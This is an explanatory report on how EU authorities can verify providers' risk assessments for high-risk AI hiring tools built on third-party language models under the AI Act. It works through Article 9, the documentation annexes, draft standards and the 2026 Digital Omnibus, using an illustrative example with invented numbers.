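# How regulators can verify risk assessments for high-risk AI built on general-purpose models

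## What does it mean to verify the risk assessment of an AI system built on someone else's model?

Many companies that sell AI products, such as credit scorers or software that sorts job applications, build them on a general-purpose model that they pay another company to use. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks. If errors in the product could seriously harm people, the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires the company selling it to assess and reduce its risks before putting it on sale. A public authority may later have to verify that assessment, which means judging from evidence whether it is credible. This is difficult because much of the product's behaviour comes from the model, and the company may know little more about the model than its maker has published.

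According to *AI Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law, people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly denied a job or a public benefit. This is one reason the law regulates such systems.

### A hiring tool and the companies behind it

A hypothetical small software firm sells a tool for ranking job applicants. An employer uploads CVs, and the tool combines each one with the job description and a written instruction (a prompt). It sends this text through a programming interface to a large language model that another company runs. The model returns a score with a short justification. The tool then sorts the applicants by score and shows the list to the employer's recruiters. The firm pays for each request and has not trained the model any further. One of its clients uses the tool to screen 10,000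 applicants a year.

The model supplier is the company that makes and runs the language model. The system provider is the software firm, which builds the finished product, sells it under its own name and is responsible for its compliance with the law. The deployer is the client, which uses the tool in its own work. The applicants have no contract with the firm or the model supplier and may never learn whose model processed their CVs.

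The firm knows its own part of the tool well. It wrote the prompts, it can store every score the model returns, and it can run as many tests as it is willing to pay for. But it does not know what text the supplier trained the model on, so it cannot check that text for patterns from decades of biased hiring. It has seen only the evaluation results the supplier published, and the unpublished results might include a test on this kind of task. It also does not know when the supplier will next update the model or what the update will change.

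The Act sets separate rules for models and systems, but the line between them is blurrier than the law suggests. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues searched the academic literature and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found many definitions of an AI system but far fewer of an AI model, and many of the model definitions define it only by its relation to the system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under that definition, the hiring firm's prompt, its sorting rule and the screen recruiters see are all part of the system.

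Faults can arise in the underlying model or in what a developer builds on it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because components they had added to the system had elicited the output. A 2023 case in Italy concerned the model itself. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then allowed the service back once OpenAI had added disclosures for users. The disclosures changed the service, but the data may have stayed embedded in the model. The firm could introduce a fault into the hiring tool by asking for "an uninterrupted career" in the prompt, or it could inherit one from a model that scores foreign degrees too low whatever the prompt.

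### Why the main duty falls on the system provider

Under the Act, risk depends heavily on what a system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a central place to the "intended purpose", the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider sets that purpose and must then judge, under the authorities' supervision, whether it makes the system high-risk.

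The guidelines do not justify this rule, but a reason is easy to supply. The same language model can tidy up an email or screen out a job applicant. Its supplier may serve many thousands of customers and cannot examine what each of them does with it. The hiring firm knows that its product ranks people for jobs, chose that purpose, and can change the prompt or withdraw the tool if the results are bad. The rule therefore makes the company that knows the use responsible. The drawback is that a different company holds the knowledge of the model, which the Act tries to address by requiring the two to agree in writing on what information and help the supplier will give.

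Because the provider's obligations depend on the system's purpose, they can pass to someone else. The European Commission notes that a deployer or another third party may take them on by putting its own name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying one, or by giving an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer that bought a general office chatbot and set it up to rank job applicants could take on the obligations in this last way. If a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose under the draft guidelines. A provider cannot rely on terms of service that forbid hiring decisions if its advertisements show the product ranking candidates.

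Certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and the Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The deployer's assessment covers one organisation's use of the system, so it does not replace the provider's risk assessment, which has to cover the product as sold to every client.

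Supervision is also split between system and model. As the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains, national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for AI systems, and the AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces those for general-purpose models. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, shifted this boundary in July 2026. Its official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The hiring firm has no corporate tie to its model supplier, so a national authority supervises the firm, the AI Office supervises the supplier, and neither ordinarily supervises the whole chain.

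### Which systems are high-risk, and when the duties begin

An AI system can be high-risk by two routes. The first, through product safety law, covers AI that is itself a product under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, if those laws require an independent body to assess the product before sale. Software that helps steer a surgical robot is a typical example. The Omnibus narrowed this route slightly. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

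The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises its eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential services, which includes credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The hiring tool falls under employment. The European Commission's draft examples include a very similar system, which employment agencies use to rank candidates for vacancies from the information in their CVs. The Commission classes it as high-risk because its recommendations directly affect which candidates the agency refers to employers. The firm could not avoid this classification by arguing that a recruiter makes the final choice. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk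 AI* interprets the test as whether the output heavily influences who advances, even when a human is formally responsible for the decision.

The duties for high-risk systems do not begin until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The Omnibus moved these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, mainly because companies had neither the guidance nor the technical standards they needed. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

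Most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to machinery, cars and aircraft, which are listed in a separate part of Annex I. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool that private employers bought in 2026 could remain exempt for years if its design never changes significantly. To keep the example simple, suppose the firm starts selling its tool in January 2028, when the duties for Annex III already apply.

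The Commission's guidelines on classification, which should settle many borderline cases, were due on 2 February 2026, but no final version appears to have come out by early December. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. That version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them would be wise to record its reasons.

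### Three things a supervisor may check

Suppose an official of the national authority asks the hiring firm for its risk assessment. "Verifying" it could mean three things. The official could check whether the firm carried out an assessment and covered the points the law lists. She could check whether the assessment is sound, meaning its reasoning holds and its tests support its estimates. Or she could check whether the tool itself is acceptably safe for the people it ranks. These checks need different evidence, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

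Suppose an official with a checklist would find nothing missing from the firm's file. The file identifies discrimination as a risk and describes how the firm tested for it. The firm took 200 real CVs and made two copies of each, identical except that one had a typical man's name and the other a typical woman's. The two copies' scores differed by less than one point in a hundred on average. The firm concludes that the remaining risk of sex discrimination is low, adds that recruiters review every list, and has a director sign the document.

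The client invites the top 500 of its 10,000 applicants to interview, or 5%. Suppose that 1,000 of the applicants have a gap of a year or more in their work history, most of them women who were caring for children, and that they are on average as well qualified as the rest. A fair ranking would put about 50 of them in the top 500. But the model gives lower scores to CVs with gaps, and only 20 make the top 500. About 30 people a year, most of them women, lose an interview at this one client for a reason unrelated to their ability to do the job. The name test could not have revealed this, because both copies of a CV contain the same gap. The recruiters do not notice either, because they read from the top of the list and stop at 500.

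The assessment exists, but the tool is unsafe. A competent reader could have caught the problem in the file, because a test that varies only names cannot support a conclusion about sex discrimination in general. Checking soundness can catch such problems, but it requires someone who understands both testing and hiring.

Even a sound assessment does not guarantee a safe tool. Suppose instead that the firm did test for career gaps, used enough CVs, and found no effect. Three months later the supplier updates the model, and the new version marks down applicants with gaps. The tool is now unsafe, although the assessment was sound when the firm wrote it. A firm that assessed nothing may also, by luck, sell a tool that treats everyone fairly. It has still broken the law, and nobody has grounds to expect the tool to stay fair after the next update.

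Deciding whether a system is "acceptably" safe is partly a value judgement. Any ranking of 10,000 applicants will contain errors, and someone has to decide how many people wrongly denied an interview is too many, and whether it matters if most of them belong to one group. The Act leaves that judgement first to the provider, which is one more reason for an outsider to review it.

Supervisors are drawn to the weakest of these checks because it takes the least work. An official can compare a file with a list of required headings in an afternoon, but judging the tests requires expertise, and finding out how the tool treats real applicants requires data that clients may not have kept. An authority that only counted complete files could report excellent compliance and know almost nothing about safety. Campaigners have raised a similar worry about the makers of the most powerful models. Uuk describes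 an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

Knowing little about the model hardly affects an official's ability to check whether a risk assessment exists, but it makes checking whether the assessment is sound considerably harder, because some of the firm's estimates rest on assumptions about the model that neither she nor the firm can confirm from the file. She can partly check whether the system is safe without knowing anything about the model, by comparing who applied with who got an interview, but only after applicants have been rejected.

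## What must the provider's risk assessment contain?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a "risk management system", a process that the provider plans, documents and repeats for as long as the product is in use. The risk assessment that an official asks to see is the written record of this process.

### The steps of Article 9

The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists four steps. The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. For the hiring firm, the main risk is discrimination. A risk is known if, for instance, researchers have reported it in similar tools. It may be foreseeable even if nobody has recorded it. For example, a competent developer would expect the tool to misread some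 CVs laid out in two columns.

The provider then estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, and evaluates whether that risk is acceptable. This step also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a client might reject everyone who scores below 70 without opening their CVs, or use the tool to score its existing staff and decide whom to dismiss.

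Once the system is on sale, the provider adds to the assessment any risks that monitoring of real use reveals. Monitoring data do not exist before the first sale, so every assessment starts out incomplete.

Finally, the provider adopts measures against the risks. This step mentions only the risks identified for the intended use, but a later paragraph extends the duty to all risks identified and evaluated in the earlier steps, so the provider must also address any dangerous misuse it has identified.

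Article 9 also sets an order for the measures. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. To address the career gaps that lowered applicants' scores, the firm could remove employment dates from each CV before it reaches the model and calculate years of experience in ordinary code. If some effect remained, the tool could flag affected applicants for a recruiter to read. The firm would also describe the weakness in the instructions for use. A warning is the easiest of these measures, but the order prevents the firm from relying on it alone. Removing dates may also make the tool rank people less accurately for jobs that need recent experience. The provider has to weigh such side effects on the Act's other requirements, including accuracy.

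Someone must judge the risk that still remains acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall judgement is necessary because several small risks can fall on the same people. For example, a nurse who trained abroad and then spent three years at home with a child might lose a few points each for her degree, the career gap and the layout of her CV.

The provider must test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. If the firm saw the result of its name test before deciding that a one-point difference was tolerable, the system could hardly have failed. An official can check the result against a threshold that the firm set and justified beforehand.

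All these duties under Article 9 concern only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The hiring firm cannot retrain another company's model, but it can change the prompt, correct the scores, restrict what the tool is sold for or choose another model. These are all design decisions, so the firm would have a weak argument that a bias in the model falls outside Article 9.

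### Estimating harm to a right

Engineers usually express risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, keeps this definition. According to the sample in iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, the draft extends "harm" beyond injury to include interference with a fundamental right. Such interference counts as harm even if the person suffers no material loss and doesn't know about it. An applicant whom the tool marked down because of her sex has therefore been harmed even if she would not have got the job otherwise, so the firm doesn't have to guess who would have been hired.

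Probability is the easier half of risk to quantify, but a single rejection rarely reveals discrimination, so the firm has to compare groups. In the earlier example, 2% of applicants with career gaps reached the interview list, compared with 5.3% of the other applicants. The estimate consists of the difference between these rates and the number of people it affects.

Severity is harder, and the draft standard does not require a number for it. The firm could use an ordered scale such as minor, serious and very serious, and explain each rating. The explanation could cover whether the applicant can discover and contest the error, and whether the same CV will fail in the same way at every employer that uses the tool. The draft also counts people as potentially vulnerable when they depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood, which could describe many job seekers. Companies often turn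 such scales into scores and multiply them by a score for probability. This gives a false impression of measurement, because a harm ranked 4 is not twice as bad as one ranked 2, and it can hide the judgement of severity that matters most.

The estimate is partly a legal question. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which may be limited under certain legal conditions. EU equality law can allow a neutral criterion that disadvantages one group if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. For example, a hospital may require a nursing licence even if fewer applicants from some countries hold one that it can recognise. This defence does not cover a system that gives applicants lower scores because it parsed their foreign licences badly. The licence requirement and the parsing error could produce the same gap in interview rates,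 so the firm must record the cause of any gap as well as its size.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The provider makes the first judgement of what risk is acceptable, because Article 9 assigns that judgement to nobody else. The draft standard prEN 18228 requires the provider to establish objective criteria for acceptability but sets no acceptable levels itself. It defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so the provider, which may be a small software firm with a commercial interest in the product, must work out what society would tolerate.

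Before the Act was final, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argued that the Commission's original approach, which required "any" residual risk to be judged acceptable, was unworkable. It recommended judging risks by what is reasonable and by weighing costs against benefits, with more stakeholder involvement and more guidance from regulators. The final text partly addresses these concerns by referring to the "relevant" residual risk of each hazard and leaving out risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce. But it contains no explicit cost-benefit test, and it requires providers to improve the design as far as is technically feasible.

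How much weight providers may give to cost is therefore open to argument. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable residual risk to precaution, proportionality and a safety-regulation principle called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Regulators commonly apply ALARP by requiring a company to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose two people could read every CV alongside the hiring tool and catch nearly all its errors. This is technically feasible, so on a strict reading of Article 9 the firm might have to design its product that way. Under ALARP the firm could refuse, because having people read every CV would remove the need for the tool.

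ALARP seems the more workable reading, but it makes it more important who does the weighing. The firm pays for each improvement while the applicants bear the errors, so a firm that decides alone has a reason to overstate costs. One remedy is to consult the people affected. The 2025 draft of the European quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), recommends doing so from the start, including on the criteria for acceptable risk, and gives the recruitment of workers as an example where consultation is essential. However, a provider can follow the standard without adopting this recommendation. An official can still reject the firm's criterion, but until regulators publish their own levels of acceptable risk, she has only her own judgement to rely on.

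### One entry in the hiring firm's register

A risk register lists hazards, with an estimate, measures and a decision for each. The entry below concerns errors in reading CVs, and all its numbers are invented. One client has 10,000 applicants a year, of whom 8,000 send standard CVs and 2,000 send unusual ones, with foreign qualifications, long career breaks or uncommon layouts. An error means the tool overlooks or misreads a qualification or a job and scores the applicant too low.

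Before testing, the firm set two thresholds. Errors must affect no more than 1% of all CVs, and neither group's error rate may be more than 1.5 times the other's. In the test, the tool misread 0.5% of standard CVs and 2% of unusual ones. At this client, that means 40 errors in each group, even though an applicant with an unusual CV is four times as likely to be affected. Overall, the tool misreads 80 of 10,000 CVs, or 0.8%, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. If the firm had chosen only the overall rate as its metric, the register would have shown a pass.

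| Part of the entry | Content (numbers invented) | Does it rest on facts only the model supplier has? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool misreads a CV and lowers the score | No |
| Suspected cause | The model saw few CVs of this kind in training | Yes: what the training data contained |
| People exposed | 8,000 with standard CVs and 2,000 with unusual ones | No: the client's records show this |
| Errors before measures | 0.5% and 2%, or 40 and 40 a year | Partly: the firm measured the rates, but they may be too low if the model had seen the test CVs in training |
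| Severity | Serious: the applicant may lose an interview, and the error may recur at other employers | No |
| Design measure | Applicants with unusual CVs check and correct the extracted facts before scoring | No |
| Errors after the measure | 0.5% and 0.7%, or 40 and 14 a year | Partly: for the same reason as before |
| Other weaknesses in reading CVs | None that the firm knows of | Yes: the supplier's unpublished evaluations |
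| Period for which the estimate holds | Until the model changes | Yes: the supplier's plans for updates |

After the measure, unusual CVs fail 1.4 times as often as standard ones, which is within the threshold. The firm also tells clients to have a recruiter read the original CV whenever an applicant has not confirmed the extracted facts. It should not lower the failure rate to account for errors it hopes recruiters will catch, because it has not tested whether they catch any.

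Most errors would not deprive anyone of an interview. If 5% of each group would otherwise have been invited, the 40 errors per group would deprive about two of the 400 people with standard CVs and two of the 100 with unusual ones of an interview. Across 50 clients of this size, about 100 people per group would lose an interview each year before the measure. The firm should therefore estimate the risk for the product as a whole, even though each client would see only a few cases.

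The entry still has value even though some of its lines depend on the supplier. The firm can state each of those lines as an assumption, explain what would follow if it were false, and reduce its dependence on the supplier where possible. For example, it could test with newly written CVs, which the model cannot have seen in training. The reliability of all the rates also depends on how many CVs the firm tested.

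### What goes into the file

The register forms part of the technical documentation, which the provider must prepare before sale and keep up to date. Annex IV of the Act sets its minimum contents:

- a general description of the system, with its intended purpose, its version and the instructions for use
- how the provider developed it, including any pre-trained systems or third-party tools and how the provider used, integrated or modified them
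- the design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for and, where relevant, a description of the training data
- the measures for human oversight and for cybersecurity
- the test procedures, data and metrics, with test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the system's limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people, and its foreseeable unintended outcomes
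- the risk management system under Article 9
- changes over the system's life, the standards applied, the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring after sale

To judge the firm's conclusions in the risk management chapter, an official must trace each estimate back to the test reports and each assumption back to the design description. The hiring firm can fill in most headings from its own records. Under the heading for third-party tools, however, it can describe how it calls the model but not how the model arrives at a score. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) rephrases this part of Annex IV as a question about whether the provider can see the whole computation, including what third-party components do. The hiring firm cannot, and the file should record this.

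The amended Article 11, in the text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lets small and medium-sized enterprises provide the Annex IV elements in a simplified manner. The July 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", the next size up. The Commission must create a form for the purpose, which companies that choose the simplified route must use and notified bodies must accept. The documentation must still demonstrate compliance and let authorities assess it, and Article 9 has no lighter version for small firms. Misreading forty CVs does the same harm whatever the provider's size. A shorter file leaves less room for the reasoning behind an estimate, so an official may more often have to ask for the underlying test records.

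### Training data the firm has never seen

Article 10 requires the data sets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The provider must also examine them for bias. For systems developed without "techniques involving the training of AI models", these requirements apply only to the testing data.

The exception can be read in two ways when the hiring firm trains nothing but its supplier trained the model. On one reading, whether it applies depends on what the provider did in developing the system. Punzi and colleagues take this approach for a recruitment system that uses a third-party model without further training, and frame their questions on Article 10 around testing data. On the other reading, any system that contains a trained model uses training techniques, whoever did the training, and the exception covers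 only software such as hand-written rules. The firm would then have to vouch for data it has never seen, which it could do only with the supplier's help. If suppliers refused, closed models might become unusable for hiring.

The narrower duty better fits the exception's reference to the "development" of the system, and a provider can actually perform it. But it does not require anyone to show that the model's training text represented the applicants in a particular labour market, or that the people who rated the model's answers during training did not favour one style of self-presentation. It also does not require anyone to check whether the training text contained the CVs the firm later used as a test. Article 9 still obliges the firm to look for the consequences, but the firm will find them only in the cases it thinks of testing.

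The law also limits the data a firm can use to test for bias. To learn whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group or people with disabilities, the firm may need to know who belongs to those groups. Article 4a, which the July 2026 amendment added, allows providers to process such sensitive data when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. A firm that sends its test CVs to a supplier's interface would therefore have to keep the ethnic labels on its own computers. A CV that mentions a disability is harder to handle, because the text sent to the supplier would itself contain sensitive data.

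### The European standards

A provider can reduce its legal uncertainty by following a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's request for the AI standards, once the Official Journal of the EU publishes a reference to a standard, systems that conform to it benefit from a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers. An authority then assumes that the system meets those requirements unless it has evidence otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that complies in another way must justify its method.

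Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has reached this stage. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN, shows that DIN's public comment period closed on 11 November, and iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. If it is published then, the Commission will have about eight months to review and cite the standard before the duties for hiring tools begin.

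The order of publication matters because a quality management system is the set of procedures a company follows in its work, and good procedures do not guarantee a sound risk estimate. According to the table of legal effects in the 2025 draft of EN 18286, the presumption of conformity for the risk management element holds only if the provider also uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. A hiring firm that followed the quality standard in December 2026 could not use it as proof that its estimate of CV-reading errors was sound.

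The 2025 draft requires the provider to set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance, decide how to verify what they deliver and keep records of the checks. The provider must also ensure that supplied components "remain within the control" of its own quality system. The clause covers software, data and services such as model training. It does not name general-purpose models, but a model reached through an interface would seem to fall under it. The clause suits a car maker buying brakes better than a small firm paying for access to a language model. The draft suggests, for example, that a provider tell suppliers which checks it intends to carry out on their premises. A firm that pays for each request has little chance of arranging such a visit, and the draft does not require the supplier to allow it. More realistically, the firm can record which version of the model each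 version of its product uses, run its own acceptance tests and prepare to switch suppliers.

The risk management draft has no separate main clause on bought-in components. Its process covers hazards of the AI system as a whole, so the provider would have to identify the model's weaknesses through the general steps for identifying the system's characteristics and hazards. This rightly makes the provider responsible, since it knows how the system will be used, but the draft gives no special method for estimating a risk whose cause the provider cannot see.

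Outsiders have had difficulty following how the standards are written. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to get more openness from the organisations that write them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). DIN sells the risk management draft from €173.40, which a company can easily afford but which is an obstacle for an applicant who wants to know how much error a provider may call acceptable.

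### A toolkit for building the evidence

Until the risk management standard is finished, providers need another way to turn the articles into practical tasks. Punzi and colleagues, researchers in Pisa and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, developed the HR-RAI toolkit for this purpose. Its scenario closely resembles that of the hiring tool.

The group broke Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and wrote between one and 22 questions for each, 488 in all. For a sample of the questions, they also gave examples of relevant evidence. The questions under Article 9 include whether the provider has analysed the risks of integrating a third-party model, including limited transparency, biased outputs and updates outside its control. They also cover how the provider defines and measures acceptable residual risk, and why each remaining risk is acceptable. Developers answer with test results,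 design documents and risk analyses, which compliance staff use to decide whether the system meets each requirement.

The method is strongest in its questions on data. One question is which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. The suggested evidence includes the prompt templates and the results of ablation tests, in which the developer removes one attribute at a time from a CV and sees how the score changes. An ablation test on career breaks could have exposed the fault that the hiring firm's name test missed.

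The toolkit sets no pass marks, so a firm can answer every question and still choose a poor threshold. The paper illustrates its use with a simplified example and leaves trials with real recruitment systems and the involvement of affected people to later work. The toolkit is useful for verification because it links a legal requirement to a specific question and a document that an official could ask to see. In the examples, that link is weakest for closed models, where some answers rest on "model cards", short descriptions that the supplier writes about its own product. For open models, whose internals a provider can inspect, the group can add evidence such as an analysis of which features drive a score.

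## What can the provider learn about the model, and what stays hidden?

The hiring firm's risk register left four questions that only the model supplier could answer: what the training data contained, whether it included the test CVs, what the unpublished evaluations had found, and when the next update would come. The AI Act gives the firm two grounds for asking, though neither guarantees an answer to any of them. Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give standard documentation to companies that build on those models. Article 25 requires a supplier whose model goes into a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system provider on what further information and help it will give.

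### The standard documentation

Under Article 53, the supplier keeps two sets of documentation. One is for system providers, and the European Union's *Annex XII* lists its minimum contents. The other, described in Annex XI, is for the AI Office and national authorities, who receive it only if they ask.

| Information about the model | For system providers (Annex XII) | For authorities on request (Annex XI) |
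|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, suitable kinds of system, acceptable use policy, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Format of inputs and outputs | Yes, with their maximum size | Yes |
| Software versions, and how the model works with outside hardware and software | Yes | Not listed |
| Instructions and tools for building the model into a system | Yes | Yes |
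| Type and origin of the training data, and how the supplier curated it | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and main characteristics of the data, how the supplier selected it, checks for unsuitable sources and for bias | No | Yes |
| Training methods, main design choices, what the model optimises for | No | Yes |
| Computing power and energy used | No | Yes |
| Detailed evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing | No | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" |

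The Act uses "systemic risk" for the danger that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm. For other models, Article 53 still requires the supplier to record evaluation results for the authorities, but Annex XI does not specify the details.

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published by the Commission in July 2025, combines the two sets in a single Model Documentation Form. The form marks which items should go to system providers, the AI Office or national authorities. It largely follows the split in the table, so a supplier can complete the whole form without telling the hiring firm anything about its checks for bias.

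Most of what the firm receives is for connecting to the model rather than judging it. Under training data, a supplier could truthfully write that it used web pages, licensed books and computer code, and that it removed duplicates and low-quality text. The firm would still not know how many CVs the data contained, or from which countries. The number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) is no more useful, because nobody can work out from it how the model will treat a Romanian nursing diploma. The supplier's bias checks and its account of what the model optimises for might help explain why a candidate with career gaps scored low, but both are in the set of documents meant for the authorities.

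The firm can argue that it is entitled to more. Annex XII sets a minimum, and Article 53 also requires documentation that gives system providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and lets them meet their own obligations. The firm could say it cannot estimate the risk of discrimination without the supplier's results for different groups of people. The supplier could answer that Article 53 protects trade secrets, and that the firm can measure such differences itself by testing the tool. The law does not settle this disagreement.

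Suppliers that signed the transparency chapter of the Code have promised to provide information beyond the form, normally within 14 days, when a system provider requests it and needs it for those two purposes. This is the provider's best way to get a specific answer today, but it applies only if the supplier has signed. Meta, for example, declined to sign the Code in July 2025.

Article 53 also requires suppliers to publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's template, the summary lists the main data sources, including the largest web domains from which the supplier collected text. If a large job site is listed, the firm has reason to suspect that the model was trained on many CVs like those the site hosts, but the firm still cannot tell whether a particular test CV was among them.

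### Getting the documents

The duties under Article 53 began on 2 August 2025, as EU Reporter's *Commission publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) noted. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It gave suppliers of models on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a firm that builds on an older model may have to wait for that model's documentation.

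Large suppliers have set up ways to request information about their models. OpenAI takes requests for model documentation through a web form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*. Google has a contact page, *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, where the AI Office, national authorities and system providers can ask about the information in its model documentation form. Google's page does not serve job applicants or independent researchers, so they have to rely on what suppliers choose to publish.

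The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard by university researchers, measures how much developers disclose publicly about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from new criteria and newly scored companies. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company with a low score may still tell its customers more in confidence, but a small firm comparing suppliers sees only the public information before it signs a contract.

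If a supplier refuses to provide what Article 53 requires, the firm can complain to the Commission, which describes the procedure in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the firm must email a signed form, explain why it qualifies, and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. This procedure should work well enough when a document is missing or a field is empty. A vague answer is harder to complain about, because the firm has to show that the supplier left out something the firm has never seen. A firm whose whole product runs on one model may also hesitate to report its supplier.

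The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model suppliers on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such suppliers, writes that the Office expected them to have their documentation ready and put extra questions to those whose models pose systemic risk. The maximum fine for breaking the model rules is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers make it more likely that the documents exist, but do little about the information that Annex XII leaves out.

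### What changed in July 2026

The Digital Omnibus amended two paragraphs of Article 25 that are easy to confuse. Paragraph 2 has the more useful list of information, but it binds the provider of an earlier AI system. Paragraph 4 covers the supplier of a model and leaves the parties to specify what information is provided.

Paragraph 2 applies when another company takes over the role of provider, for instance when an employer sets up a general office chatbot to rank job applicants. The company that sold the chatbot must then cooperate with the employer. The old text spoke only of necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. In the amended version, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, this cooperation includes, where relevant:

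- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The chatbot company can avoid all of this by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The amendment kept this exception. The word "known" also limits the duty to inform. A company that has never tested its chatbot on CVs has no known failure modes to report, and the duty does not by itself give it a reason to look for any.

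Under paragraph 4, the provider of a high-risk system and the third party that supplies a component must specify "by written agreement" the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The agreement must enable the provider "to fully comply" with the Act. The July text added "AI model" to the list of things a third party may supply, which previously named systems, tools, services, components and processes, so a supplier can no longer argue that its model falls outside the list. The paragraph exempts tools and components offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models.

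Lawmakers chose the wider reach deliberately. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to model suppliers and to make breaches punishable. The final text does both, but lawmakers did not copy the list of failure modes and testing access into paragraph 4, so the hiring firm has to negotiate for those items.

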